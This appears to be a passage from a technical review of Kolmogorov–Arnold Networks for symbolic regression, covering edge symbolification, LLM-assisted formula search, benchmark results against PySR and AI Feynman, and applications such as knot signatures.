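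The software then combines the three functions with SymPy, a program for algebra. Liu and colleagues give the printed result for this function as

$$1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}.$$

The software rounds to two decimals by default. A user who copies the formula gets errors of up to about 0.005 on the training range, because 3.14 is not quite $\pi$. It is better to print more digits, or to replace 3.14 with $\pi$ by hand.

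The refit before symbolification matters a great deal. *Example 4*, the official tutorial on symbolic regression, ranks the candidates for the same function both before and after it:

| Edge | Correct function | Rank and $R^2$ before refitting | Top candidate before refitting | Rank and $R^2$ after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from $x$ | sine | 1st, 0.9981 | sine | 1st, 0.999987 |
| from $y$ | square | 2nd, 0.9885 | cosh, 0.9911 | 1st, 0.9999997 |
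| to output | exponential | 10th, 0.9914 | sine, 0.9996 | 1st, 0.999999 |

A user who ran the automatic mode straight after pruning would have got a sine of a sum of a cosh and a sine. Cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$, and its graph looks like a parabola near zero. The network already had the right shape, but the exponential ranked only tenth because the function on the output edge was still a distorted copy of an exponential. After refitting, the exponential ranked first, and its remaining error was about an eighth of the second-best candidate's.

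### Machine precision as a test

The last training run also tests the formula. With the correct formula, the error on noiseless data can fall almost to machine precision, the limit set by rounding in the computer's arithmetic. A formula with a dozen constants is very unlikely to match 1,000 points this closely unless it agrees with the true one over the whole range of the data.

*Example 4* shows the effect of choosing a wrong function. It replaces the square on the edge from $y$ with a cosh, which fits with an $R^2$ of 0.999994, and trains again. The training error stops at 0.00126, about six million times the error of the correct formula, which makes the mistake obvious although it was almost undetectable from the $R^2$.

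A stalled error is weaker evidence than a vanishing one, however. A cosh can imitate a square as closely as one likes, since

$$\frac{2}{a^2}\bigl(\cosh(ay)-1\bigr)=y^2+\frac{a^2y^4}{12}+\dots,$$

and the extra terms vanish as $a$ shrinks. The error of 0.00126 therefore partly reflects where the optimiser stopped. Training can also stall with the right functions in place if the constants start too far from their correct values. A user who sees a plateau should try other starting points before giving up on a formula.

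This test doesn't work with real measurements, because the error can't fall much below the noise. If the noise in this example had a standard deviation of 0.05, the correct formula would have an RMSE of about 0.05000 and the formula with cosh about 0.05002. A thousand points are too few to distinguish the two reliably. The user then has to rely on simplicity, on theory or on new data from outside the original range.

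*Example 4* also reports that a one-input KAN could still identify a sine under heavy noise, but its code doesn't test this. A mismatch in array shapes gives every input the same 101 noise values, so the noise shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. This explains why the sine's $R^2$ differs by less than $10^{-11}$ between the runs with and without noise.

### Constants that move between edges

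The constants on a single edge usually mean little. Suppose the inner functions of a [2,1,1] network are $\sin(\pi x)+0.3$ and $y^2-0.1$, and the outer function is $0.8187\,e^s$, where $s$ is their sum. The network then computes

$$0.8187\,e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2+0.2}=0.8187\times1.2214\,e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}=e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2},$$

which is the original function. Scales can move in the same way. If both inner functions are half as large, the outer function can be $e^{2s}$. More generally, a network can replace $s$ by $\alpha s+\beta$, for any nonzero $\alpha$, and undo the change on the next edge. Training has no reason to prefer one version over another unless a penalty favours it.

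Some constants are redundant even within one edge. In $c\,e^{ax+b}$, raising $b$ by 1 has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by $e \approx 2.718$. Two runs can therefore produce very different constants for the same edge function.

Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, give a more extreme example. They trained a KAN on $xy/z$, a dimensionless form of Newton's gravitational potential, and obtained these edge functions:

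| Edge | Fitted function |
|---|---|
| from $x$ | $2.026\log x-0.605$ |
| from $y$ | $2.029\log y-6.302$ |
| from $z$ | $-2.029\log z-1.547$ |
| to output | $64.608\,e^{0.493s}-0.001$ |

The factor 64.608 compensates for the three inner offsets, so it is not a constant of nature. The offsets add up to −8.454, and $64.608\,e^{0.493\times(-8.454)}$ is almost exactly 1. Similarly, the factors of about 2 on the logarithms, multiplied by 0.493, give about 1. Only the combined formula is worth interpreting, and only after a program has simplified it and refitted its remaining constants.

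### Choices left to the user

The operator library has the largest influence on the formula. In an example from *kan package*, the automatic mode ran on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ without a refit after pruning. With the default library, it chose a sine, a cosh and an arctangent. When the user limited the library to the exponential, the sine and the square, it chose all three correctly, although the square and the exponential fit their edges less well than the cosh and the arctangent had. In effect, the user supplied much of the answer, which is reasonable when theory rules out the other functions. But we learn little from such a success about what the data alone could have revealed.

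By default, the search only tries values of $a$ and $b$ between −10 and 10. This may explain why Fan and colleagues extracted $J_0(9.91x_1)$ instead of the correct $J_0(20x_1)$.

Users can also set some edges by hand, for instance when a physical law suggests a particular form, and leave the others to the software. With in-context selection, they can evaluate each candidate by the error of the whole network instead of its fit to one edge's curve.

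If no function matches an edge well, the edge can stay a spline. This gives a partial formula, such as $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+g(y))$ with a plot of $g$. The automatic mode replaces an edge function with the best candidate even when that candidate fits badly, so a partial formula often represents the network more faithfully. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025) builds this option into its method, which uses symbolic terms where they suffice and dense splines elsewhere.

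### Formula search with language models

A fixed library cannot contain every function a scientist might need. Harvey and colleagues replace it with a language model, mostly GPT-4o, which also accepts images. They reason that a person who sees a plot of a decaying wave will quickly guess a sine times an exponential, and that a language model may have learned a similar skill.

LLM-LEx, the method for a single curve, combines a language model with a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and builds new ones from the better old ones. Every candidate starts as a constant. The program then sends the language model a plot of the curve and two candidates, drawn at random with better ones more likely, and requests an improved formula. The model returns a formula with unspecified constants, which a numerical optimiser fits to the data. The program scores the result and adds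 it to the next generation. A typical run, with 25 candidates and ten generations, took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, though sending requests in parallel makes it much faster.

Harvey and colleagues tested LLM-LEx on 20 randomly generated one-variable functions, each with 100 noiseless points. It found the exact formula for 13 of them in up to two runs, while Mathematica's FindFormula command found eight. In a single run, GPT-4o and Codestral, an open model that runs on a laptop, each found 12. Several of the functions were very easy, such as $x$ and $1.54-x$, and FindFormula is only one of the competing methods. The researchers say they don't expect to beat the best existing methods, and they present the results as evidence that the approach is viable.

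The wrong formulas often fit closely but were useless as explanations. For $2e^{-3x}+e^{-x}$, the search returned a power of $x+4.673$ minus an exponential and a constant, with a tiny error. The method still recovered $51.2\cos(1.18x)$ when noise was 1% of the largest value, but at 3% it returned an exponential.

The language model also has a library of sorts, which depends on its training and instructions. Given 100 points of the Bessel function $J_0$ between −3 and 3, it closely approximated the function with a combination of polynomials and trigonometric functions. It returned $J_0$ itself only when the instructions favoured special functions and the plot ran from −10 to 10. The user therefore still influences which functions appear, but does so through the wording of the prompt.

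For functions of several variables, Harvey and colleagues use KAN-LEx, in which they train and prune a KAN, then run LLM-LEx on each edge. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, they began with a [2,4,4,1] network and 10,000 points. Pruning suggested [2,4,1,1]. After retraining, several edges were almost straight lines, so they removed a layer, and further rounds of pruning and retraining led to [2,1,1]. They describe finding a good architecture as arguably the most important step, and here it took several human decisions.

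The language model's formulas for the three edges were close to correct but cluttered:

$$0.373\sin(3.142x)+0.170\cos(10^{-6}x),\qquad 0.373y^2+10^{-5}y-0.166,$$

$$-0.031-0.050s+1.018\,e^{2.651s}.$$

The cosine is almost constant and nearly cancels the −0.166. For $x=0.2$ and $y=0.6$, the three formulas together give 2.578, while the true value is 2.580. SymPy then simplifies the combined expression, an optimiser refits its constants, and the language model can drop negligible terms or recognise a series. A last refit gave the correct formula, with 3.141593 in place of $\pi$.

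KAN-LEx also recovered $xy$ and $xy/z$. All three tests used noiseless data and formulas that a small KAN can represent exactly, and none compared KAN-LEx with ordinary per-edge fitting. *Hello, KAN!* recovers the first of these functions with a library of ten operators and no language model, so it is unclear how much the language model adds on such problems. SymPy had already found $xy$ when the language model was asked for nine improvements, and all nine replies were equivalent to it.

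In a harder test, Harvey and colleagues applied KAN-LEx to the seven one-variable functions that LLM-LEx had missed, hoping that a KAN would split them into simpler pieces. KAN-LEx recovered only $2e^{-3x}+e^{-x}$, and they concluded that the approach was largely ineffective on these functions. Splitting a function into edge functions helps only if training finds ones that are easier to identify than the original.

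In his workshop slides *Interpretable AI for Scientific Discovery*, Ruehle (2025) adds that a user can tell the language model which field the data come from, such as cosmology. This could help when a field has characteristic formulas, but it could also steer the search towards a familiar wrong answer. He claims in the abstract of his talk *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that the approach makes symbolic regression scalable in high-dimensional settings. The examples in the paper have at most three inputs, so that claim still needs evidence.

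Other researchers have since tried giving language models more detailed feedback. In *EvoVLM*, Lee and Choe supply $R^2$ values and plots of the proposed curve over the data. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* measures how much each component of a proposed equation improves accuracy and keeps only the useful ones. Scoring components might also help with cluttered edge formulas like those above, because a single overall score can't show that the cosine acts as a constant.

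## Tests on functions whose formula is known

A tester who knows the formula that generated the data can judge a KAN by its prediction error on new data, or require exact recovery, where the extracted formula is algebraically equivalent to the original. A low error does not imply exact recovery, because a spline network can predict very well without containing any recognisable formula.

### Products, quotients and distances

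Liu and colleagues first tried the procedure on six small functions. For $xy$, they started with a [2,5,1] KAN, and pruning reduced it to a [2,2,1] KAN that uses the identity mentioned earlier, $2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$.

One hidden node receives $x$ and $y$ through linear functions, so its value is $x+y$. The other receives them through quadratic functions, so its value is $x^2+y^2$. The output edges take half the square of the first value and subtract half of the second, which gives $xy$. For $x=3$ and $y=2$, the result is $25/2-13/2=6$.

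Quotients of positive numbers need only one hidden node, since $x/y=\exp(\log x-\log y)$, and pruning reduced a [2,5,1] network to [2,1,1]. The distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$ needs three layers, and pruning reduced a [4,3,3,1] network to [4,2,1,1]. The two nodes in the first hidden layer compute the differences, the next edges square them, and the last edge takes the square root of their sum. The pruned network has eight edges in its first layer, but the formula needs only four, so the other four have to be nearly zero. Liu and colleagues knew in advance that the formula needs at least three layers, but a user with only the data would have to find the depth by trial and error.

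In July 2026, *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* repeated the test on $xy$ in a separate MATLAB implementation, with 1,000 training points:

| Model | Parameters | Test RMSE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2,5,1] KAN | 255 | 0.0072 | 15.8 s |
| [2,2,1] KAN, pruned and retrained | 102 | 0.00052 | 0.99 s |
| Symbolic formula | 9 | $2.6\times10^{-17}$ | 0.05 s |

Both KANs have 17 parameters per edge, so more flexible curves can't explain why the error falls fourteenfold after pruning, although they might explain the drop in the same paper's test on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. The final formula's error is at the level of rounding, so the formula is clearly right.

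It is less clear how much of this formula came from fitting. Six symbolic edges with four scale and shift parameters each would have 24 parameters, but the paper reports nine, so the conversion must have fixed or merged many of them. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, the paper reports a final error of exactly zero. A numerical fit would almost never get $\pi$ right to the last stored digit, so the conversion probably replaced the fitted constants with exact ones. Replacing 3.1416 with $\pi$ is sensible, but the final errors then mainly confirm that the chosen functions and constants were correct.

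A small network can also predict better than a large one. Liu and colleagues trained KANs on 1,000 points from $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ and made the grids finer during training. The test error of a [2,5,1] network fell until the grid had about 50 intervals, then rose as the network began to overfit. This is close to the 67 intervals they expected, at which the network's 15 edges together have about as many parameters as there are data points. A [2,1,1] network, which has only three edges, could use finer grids before overfitting and reached a lower test error.

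### Twenty-seven Feynman equations

Liu and colleagues also ran tests on 27 Feynman equations in dimensionless form, which reduces the number of inputs. For example, the centre of mass $(m_1r_1+m_2r_2)/(m_1+m_2)$ has four inputs, but its dimensionless form $(1+ab)/(1+a)$ has two. Nineteen of the 27 dimensionless equations have only two inputs.

They compared four kinds of network:

- Hand-built KANs, whose shapes they worked out from the formulas.
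- Unpruned KANs with hidden rows of five nodes and two to six layers.
- Pruned KANs, which started from the same shapes and trained with an overall penalty strength of 0.01 or 0.001.
- MLPs with hidden rows of five nodes and two to six layers, using tanh, ReLU or SiLU as the fixed nonlinear function.

The KANs' grids grew from 3 to 200 intervals during training. Liu and colleagues tried three seeds for each setting and reported the lowest test error for each kind of network.

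Pruned KANs had the lowest error on ten equations, MLPs on nine, unpruned KANs on five and hand-built KANs on three. Pruned KANs beat MLPs on 15 of the 27 equations and unpruned KANs on 14, so pruning made little difference to accuracy overall. Liu and colleagues conclude that KANs and MLPs perform about equally well on these equations. They suspect that the equations are too easy to reveal a difference, because most are smooth or monotonic.

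The MLPs were at a disadvantage, however, because an MLP of shape [2,5,1] has 21 parameters, while a KAN of the same shape with 200 intervals has about 3,000. A comparison with equal numbers of parameters could therefore be less favourable to KANs. The published errors are also biased low for every kind of network, because Liu and colleagues chose the best runs by their test error. This favours networks with more runs. With three seeds per setting, each equation had 30 runs of pruned KANs but only three of the hand-built KAN.

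Here are five of the equations, with errors multiplied by 1,000:

| Formula | Hand-built shape | Best pruned shape | Hand-built | Pruned | Unpruned | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_0e^{-a}$ | [2,1,1] | [2,2,1,1,1,2,1] | 3.45 | 0.501 | 0.312 | 0.399 |
| $1+a+2\sqrt a\cos\delta$ | [2,3,2,1] | [2,2,1] | 0.0757 | 0.00491 | 0.341 | 0.567 |
| $\sin^2(n\theta/2)/\sin^2(\theta/2)$ | [2,3,2,2,1,1] | [2,3,2,3,1,1] | 385 | 1.03 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
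| $n_0(1+a\cos\theta)$ | [3,3,3,2,2,1] | [3,3,1,1] | 7.10 | 8.52 | 5.03 | 0.592 |
| $(a+b)/(1+ab)$ | [2,2,2,2,2,1] | [2,2,1] | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.53 | 0.620 |

In the first row, a hand-built [2,1,1] network can represent the formula exactly, with a logarithm, a straight line and an exponential. The best pruned network has six layers and is more accurate than the hand-built one, but it would be much harder to read. The network with the lowest error can therefore be a poor starting point for extracting a formula.

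The second row is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues designed a three-layer network for this formula, but pruning found one with two layers and an error about 15 times lower. Two layers are enough because

$$1+a+2\sqrt a\cos\delta=(\sqrt a+\cos\delta)^2+\sin^2\delta.$$

One hidden node can compute $\sqrt a+\cos\delta$, which its output edge squares, while the other passes $\sin^2\delta$ to the output unchanged. The published shape and error are consistent with this solution but don't prove that the network learned it.

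The largest failure is in the third row, where the hand-built network had an error of 0.385. Two other hand-built networks also had errors above 0.1. Training can evidently fail even when the network's shape was designed for the formula, though some of these failures may be bad luck, since each equation had only three runs.

The table gives only errors and network shapes, so it does not show whether any network recovered the exact formula. The errors are also too large to imply exact recovery. In *Example 4*, an incorrect formula with a cosh in place of the square had a training error of 0.00126, and many of the networks here have errors of about that size.

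### Velocity addition

The last row of the table is the relativistic rule for adding velocities. In units where the speed of light is 1, two velocities $u$ and $v$ along the same line combine to $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. Liu and colleagues' hand-built network has five layers: two for the product $uv$, one for the reciprocal of $1+uv$ and two for the final multiplication. Pruning found a network with only two layers, and they explain this with an identity from relativity:

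$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v).$$

The function artanh is the inverse of tanh, and it converts a velocity into a rapidity. Relativity combines velocities by adding their rapidities rather than the velocities themselves. For $u=v=0.5$, both rapidities are 0.549, their sum is 1.099, and its tanh is 0.8, which agrees with the velocity-addition formula, $(u+v)/(1+uv)=1/1.25$. Liu and colleagues mistakenly print arctan instead of artanh, which would give 0.729.

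A user who extracted this formula would not see a fraction. They would see two curves that become very steep near −1 and 1, followed by an S-shaped curve. To name the first two, the operator library would have to contain artanh. A logarithm with a scale and shift is not enough, because

$$\operatorname{artanh}u=\tfrac12\log(1+u)-\tfrac12\log(1-u)$$

combines two logarithms. The user would then need to know the identity, or derive it, to recognise the textbook rule. Liu and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because a user who had never heard of rapidity could potentially discover it from the network. That is possible, but the user would still have to do the interpretation.

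The pruned network may not have learned exactly the rapidity formula, which needs one hidden node, because the smallest pruned network with an error below 0.01 had two. The velocities in the data covered the whole range from −1 to 1, and artanh diverges at both ends, where a spline on a finite grid can't fit it. The second node may compensate for this.

### Special functions

Liu and colleagues also fitted 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions and elliptic integrals. The MLPs had hidden rows of 5 or 100 nodes, while the unpruned KANs had rows of 5. The best KAN had a lower test error than the best MLP on all 15 functions. The improvement ranged from about 15% for one Bessel function to a factor of about 330 for one Legendre function.

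Many of the KANs were surprisingly small. A [2,2,1] network fitted that Legendre function with an error of $5\times10^{-5}$. Liu and colleagues suggest that such networks could replace a large two-dimensional lookup table with a few one-dimensional ones. This would be useful for computation, but fitting these functions doesn't test formula recovery, because no ordinary formula is known for most of them. Two of the spherical harmonics in the set are easier to fit than they look, since they depend on only one of their two inputs.

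### Accurate networks without readable edges

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* measured accuracy and readability separately. It trained networks of three shapes on each of ten functions from the Nguyen set, a standard collection for testing symbolic regression. For every active edge, a program then searched for a short sum of named functions that matched the edge's curve.

Standard KANs were very accurate, with a median test error of at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 combinations of function and shape. Matching their edges to named functions was much harder. For $x^3+x^2+x$, a [1,3,1] KAN had a median RMSE of 0.00055, but in the median run no edge matched a sum of one or two named functions to within 1% of the curve's standard deviation. With three functions allowed, one edge in six matched.

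A [1,1] KAN has only one edge, which must learn the whole function. On the same problem, it matched a sum of two named functions in the median run. The extra nodes let the larger network split a simple function into pieces that were not simple. All of the larger network's edges stayed active, so this result mainly applies to unpruned networks, but it explains why a user should prune before looking for named functions.

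*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* also found that building named functions into the network during training made the edges easier to match, but only 23 of the 30 combinations then reached the same accuracy. The paper notes that readable edges can still combine into a cumbersome formula, so even a perfect readability score would not show that the original formula had been recovered exactly.

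Larger benchmarks also don't show how often a model would lead to the right formula. *Geometry-Constrained Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares 15 models on 50 equations with two to six variables, including tests with noisy training data, but scores the models only by prediction error.

### Exact recovery against PySR and AI Feynman

In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) compared how often their KAN-based method and eight other symbolic regression programs recovered the exact formula. They used Matsubara and colleagues' version of the Feynman equations, which samples the variables over physically realistic ranges. Some variables span many orders of magnitude, which makes the problems harder. A second version adds irrelevant inputs.

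The table shows how many formulas KAN-SR and three other methods recovered. PySR evolves a population of formulas. AI Feynman looks for symmetries and other simplifications, then searches for short expressions by brute force. uDSR combines several search methods, including neural networks. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez give percentages, which correspond to groups of 30, 40 and 50 equations.

| Equations | KAN-SR | PySR | uDSR | AI Feynman |
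|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (30) | 28 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Medium (40) | 24 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Hard (50) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All (120) | 58 | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| All, with irrelevant inputs | 53 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

This is a large lead, especially with irrelevant inputs. But KAN-SR differs a lot from training a deep KAN, pruning it and naming its edges. It goes through several stages and stops when one of them finds a good enough formula:

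1. A brute-force search fits simple templates, such as $\theta_1x_0x_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_1x_0/(x_1+\theta_2)+\theta_3$.
2. A KAN with a single layer fits the data, using units that either add or multiply their edge functions.
3. If that fails, the program looks for simplifications, using methods from AI Feynman. For example, if adding the same amount to two inputs never changes the output, only their difference matters, and one input can replace both.
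4. The program can also transform the target. Taking the logarithm of $\exp(\sin x_1+\sin x_2)$ leaves a sum that a single layer can fit.

KAN-SR can label an edge function with either the candidate function that fits it most closely or the one with the lowest value of $\text{MSE}\times5^\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the candidate's complexity score. Under the second rule, a candidate whose score is one point higher must have less than a fifth of the error to be chosen. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tuned the complexity scores by hand during their experiments.

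All the experiments left out the method's optional final stage, which uses deeper KANs. The results are therefore good evidence for single-layer KANs inside a larger search program, but provide almost no evidence about pruning deep ones. The KANs' contribution is also hard to isolate, because the solution rates apply to the whole program. Products and quotients are common in physics, so the brute-force templates may have solved many of the easy equations. The simplifications alone probably don't explain the lead, since AI Feynman uses them too and recovered only 11 formulas.

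Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez ran only their own method and took the other programs' results from Matsubara and colleagues, so the programs may have had different amounts of computing time or tuning. Their tables compare solution rates but not running times or formula lengths, so a user who needs an answer within an hour can't tell from them which program to choose.

With noise added to the target at 0.1% of its root mean square, KAN-SR recovered 46 formulas, compared with 58 without noise. It recovered 45 at 1% noise and 28 at 10%. This is respectable, but there are no matching results for the other programs, so it doesn't show that KAN-SR handles noise better.

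### When the data don't determine the formula

A method can also miss part of a known formula because the data contain too little information about it. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez simulated a fermentation in which microbes with concentration $X$ consume a nutrient with concentration $S$. They added 2% noise, estimated the growth rate with a neural network and gave the estimates to KAN-SR. The true and recovered growth rates were

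$$\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X+121.87)(S+105.4)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.25\,XS}{S+103.51}.$$

KAN-SR found the dependence on the nutrient but missed the factor $X+121.87$, which slows growth when the microbes become crowded. The recovered equations still predicted the concentrations well. Under the simulation's settings, $X$ can't rise above about 7, so crowding never slows growth by more than about 5%. Detecting this effect would require data from much denser cultures.

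He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, looked for a formula that physicists have known since the 1960s. It relates the masses of certain particles to two quantum numbers, the hypercharge $Y$ and the isospin $I$. One of their data sets contains just four average masses, and in all four cases $Y=2I-2$. After pruning, a [2,3,1] KAN gave a formula that they rearranged first into

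$$M=20.66\,I(I+1)-181.2\,Y-8.67\,Y^2+1344.5$$

and then into

$$M=348.03\,I(I+1)-672.3\,Y-90.51\,Y^2+689.7.$$

Both versions give the same four masses to within rounding, although their coefficients of $I(I+1)$ differ by a factor of about 17. Because $Y$ determines $I$, different sets of coefficients can give the same predictions. He and colleagues chose the second version because it resembles the known formula. Their abstract says that the KAN recovered the relation without theoretical priors. That may be fair for the fit, but theory clearly guided the choice between the two versions.

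### Are KANs less brittle?

The tests with irrelevant inputs give some support to Liu and colleagues' claim that KANs are less brittle than ordinary symbolic regression. With such inputs in the data, KAN-SR recovered 53 formulas instead of 58, while PySR recovered 8 instead of 32.

KAN-SR also fails abruptly. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez say that when a single layer with functions from the library can't represent a formula, even after simplification, their method often returns an equation that fits poorly, while other methods may still find a good one. Deeper KANs could represent more formulas, but the researchers warn that large ones become diffuse and hard to convert. This is a serious problem for the original claim, which was about KANs that a user trains and then prunes.

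A KAN trains gradually, but its final formula can change abruptly. Each edge's learned curve is replaced with one of several separate functions, so a slight change in the curve can turn a square into a cosh.

PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, so a user can look through a list of candidates. Liu and colleagues' complaint that symbolic regression programs leave nothing to inspect is therefore also too broad. The published tests don't show that a pruned KAN is less brittle than a dedicated program for finding formulas.

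## Use on scientific problems

In the tests so far, testers could compare the extracted formula with the one that generated the data, but in research the correct formula may be unknown. An extracted formula is then most convincing if its form came from the data rather than from the researchers, and if it predicts data not used to find it. Most scientific applications of pruned KANs, however, start with problems that had already been solved, so the researchers knew what they were looking for.

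### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which are quantities that don't change when a knot is deformed. One of these is the signature $\sigma$, an even whole number that comes from algebra. For a large class of knots, called hyperbolic knots, the space around the knot has a natural curved geometry, whose lengths and volumes are also invariants.

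Three geometric numbers matter most for the signature. They describe the flat parallelogram formed by unrolling the surface of a tube around the knot. One side, of length $\lambda$, corresponds to a trip along the knot. The other corresponds to a trip around the tube and has two components, $\mu_r$ parallel to the first side and $\mu_i$ perpendicular to it.

In 2021, a team at DeepMind trained an MLP to predict the signature from other invariants and measured which inputs its predictions depended on. This pointed mathematicians to the three numbers above. They noticed that the signature is strongly correlated with a quantity called the slope,

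$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2},$$

and they proved a bound on how far $2\sigma$ can be from it.

Liu and colleagues repeated the study with a [17,1,14] KAN. Its single hidden node adds up 17 curves, one for each invariant, and 14 output curves turn the sum into a score for each possible signature. With six spline coefficients on each of its 31 edges, the network has about 200 parameters. It predicted the right signature for 81.6% of the test knots. DeepMind's MLP, with four layers and a width of 300 nodes, has about 300,000 parameters and reached 78.0%. But that MLP was probably far larger than necessary, since another group soon reported about 80% from an MLP with only 60 parameters.

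The KAN software draws small edge functions faintly, so the important inputs were visible in a plot of the network. The edge from $\mu_r$ stood out most, followed by those from $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. A [3,1,14] KAN with only these three inputs reached 78.2% accuracy. DeepMind's analysis had picked the same three inputs but ranked $\mu_i$ first. To check the ranking, Liu and colleagues tried each input alone, and $\mu_r$ gave an accuracy of 65.0% while $\mu_i$ gave 43.8%.

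Symmetry also favours $\mu_r$. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature, and mirroring reverses the sign of $\mu_r$ but leaves $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ unchanged. So $\mu_i$ cannot determine the sign of the signature.

### Six formulas for the signature

Liu and colleagues then trained smaller KANs on the three important inputs and converted them into formulas. The table compares these formulas with the mathematicians' formula, A, and its last column gives their squared correlation with A. The numerator and denominator of E are divided by 4.76 for easier comparison.

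| | Source | Formula | Test accuracy | $r^2$ with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mathematicians | $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$ | 83.1% | 1 |
| B | [3,1] KAN | sum of a sine, an absolute value and a bell curve | 62.6% | 0.897 |
| C | [3,1,1] KAN | tangent of a sum of bell curves | 71.9% | 0.934 |
| D | [3,2,1] KAN | nested exponentials, sines, tangents and powers | 84.0% | 0.997 |
| E | [3,2,1] KAN and an assumed ratio | $\lambda\mu_r/(0.65\mu_i+1.27\mu_r^2+0.74\mu_i^2)$ | 82.8% | 0.997 |
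| F | one [3,1] KAN divided by another | quadratic in $\mu_r$, divided by the sum of a quadratic in $\mu_r$ and one in $\lambda$ | 77.8% | 0.977 |

D is slightly more accurate than A, but it has 22 fitted constants. One of its two hidden nodes alone contributes

$$1.04\exp\left[-9.59\left(1-0.62\sin(0.61\mu_r+7.26)-0.32\tan(0.03\lambda-6.59)-0.11e^{-1.77(0.31-\mu_i)^2}\right)^2\right],$$

after moving one bracket that is clearly misplaced in print. The correlation of 0.997 means that D and A are almost the same function over these data. The KAN had therefore learned the mathematicians' relation quite accurately, but a reader of D would have little chance of recognising it or of guessing a theorem from it.

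B and C could not have matched A exactly, because their networks combine the inputs in only one sum. Any function of $g_1(\lambda)+g_2(\mu_r)+g_3(\mu_i)$ has a property that one can check: the ratio of its slopes in the $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ directions is a function of $\mu_r$ times a function of $\mu_i$. For A, this ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_r^2-\mu_i^2}{2\mu_r\mu_i},$$

which does not split up in this way. The same argument applies to the [17,1,14] network, so its 81.6% came from an approximation to the slope or from help by the other inputs.

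Liu and colleagues obtained E by assuming that the formula was a ratio of two polynomials and fitting that ratio to a trained KAN. E resembles A, but has an extra term in $\mu_i$ and unequal coefficients on the squares. It also changes sign with $\mu_r$, as the mirror symmetry requires. However, they already knew that A was a ratio. A user who did not know A might eventually have tried a ratio, along with many other forms.

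The derivation of F also assumed a ratio, but separate KANs learned the numerator and the denominator. Liu and colleagues found it surprising that F reaches 77.8% without using $\mu_i$. As printed, however, F behaves strangely for large $\lambda$. It depends on $\lambda$ only through the term $5.36(1-0.04\lambda)^2$ in the denominator, which is smallest at $\lambda=25$. For a fixed small positive $\mu_r$, the prediction therefore grows until $\lambda=25$ and then shrinks, while A keeps growing in proportion to $\lambda$. All the accuracies come from knots in the same collection, so they are little evidence of which formula would be more accurate on a different one.

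### Searching without a chosen target

DeepMind's team had chosen the signature as the quantity to predict. There are 262,142 ways to divide the 18 invariants into inputs and outputs, far too many to try one by one. Liu and colleagues avoided having to choose which invariants to predict by training KANs to distinguish real knots from fake ones. They made the fakes by shuffling each column of the data separately, so each invariant kept its range of values but lost its connection to the others.

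The network had the shape [18,1,1], and they fixed its last edge function to a narrow bell curve with a peak of 1 at zero. To give real knots a score near 1, the hidden node's value has to be close to zero. A trained network therefore implies a relation of the form

$$g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_{18}(x_{18})\approx0,$$

and the inputs with active curves are the ones that take part in it.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" first tests the search for relations among variables on six artificial variables with two built-in relations, $x_3=\exp(\sin x_1+x_2^2)$ and $x_5=x_4^3$. The network trained with one random seed identified the variables in the first relation, and the network trained with another identified those in the second. A user therefore needs many runs and still cannot be sure of having found every relation.

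Liu and colleagues trained 200 networks on the knot data, with 100 seeds at each of two penalty strengths. The results fell into three groups. One linked the signature to $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, which is part of DeepMind's relation. Another linked the length of a short closed path in the knot's geometry to the injectivity radius, a measure of how far one can go from a point before space wraps around on itself. A scatter plot showed that the length is at most twice the radius, which they identify as a known result.

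The remaining group linked $\lambda$ and $\mu_r$ to the cusp volume $V$, the volume of the region inside the tube. The three curves looked like logarithms, which led to $V=\mu_r\lambda$. Liu and colleagues say this holds by definition, but they probably meant $\mu_i$. The parallelogram has area $\lambda\mu_i$, and the cusp volume is half of that. Also, $\mu_r$ can be negative, and then it has no real logarithm.

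They write that they have "not discovered anything new yet" but hope that deeper networks will find more relations. That seems possible, since an [18,1,1] network can only find relations that are sums of one-variable functions, and even the slope formula does not have this form. However, deeper networks would also be harder to interpret.

### Mobility edges

In a perfect crystal, an electron's wave spreads through the whole material. Disorder can confine the wave to a small region, an effect called Anderson localization, and the material then stops conducting. A mobility edge is an energy that separates spread-out states from confined ones. In one dimension, any amount of random disorder confines every state, so Liu and colleagues used models with a quasiperiodic potential. This potential varies as a wave whose period is an irrational multiple of the spacing between atoms. Physicists had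 already derived exact formulas for the mobility edges of these models.

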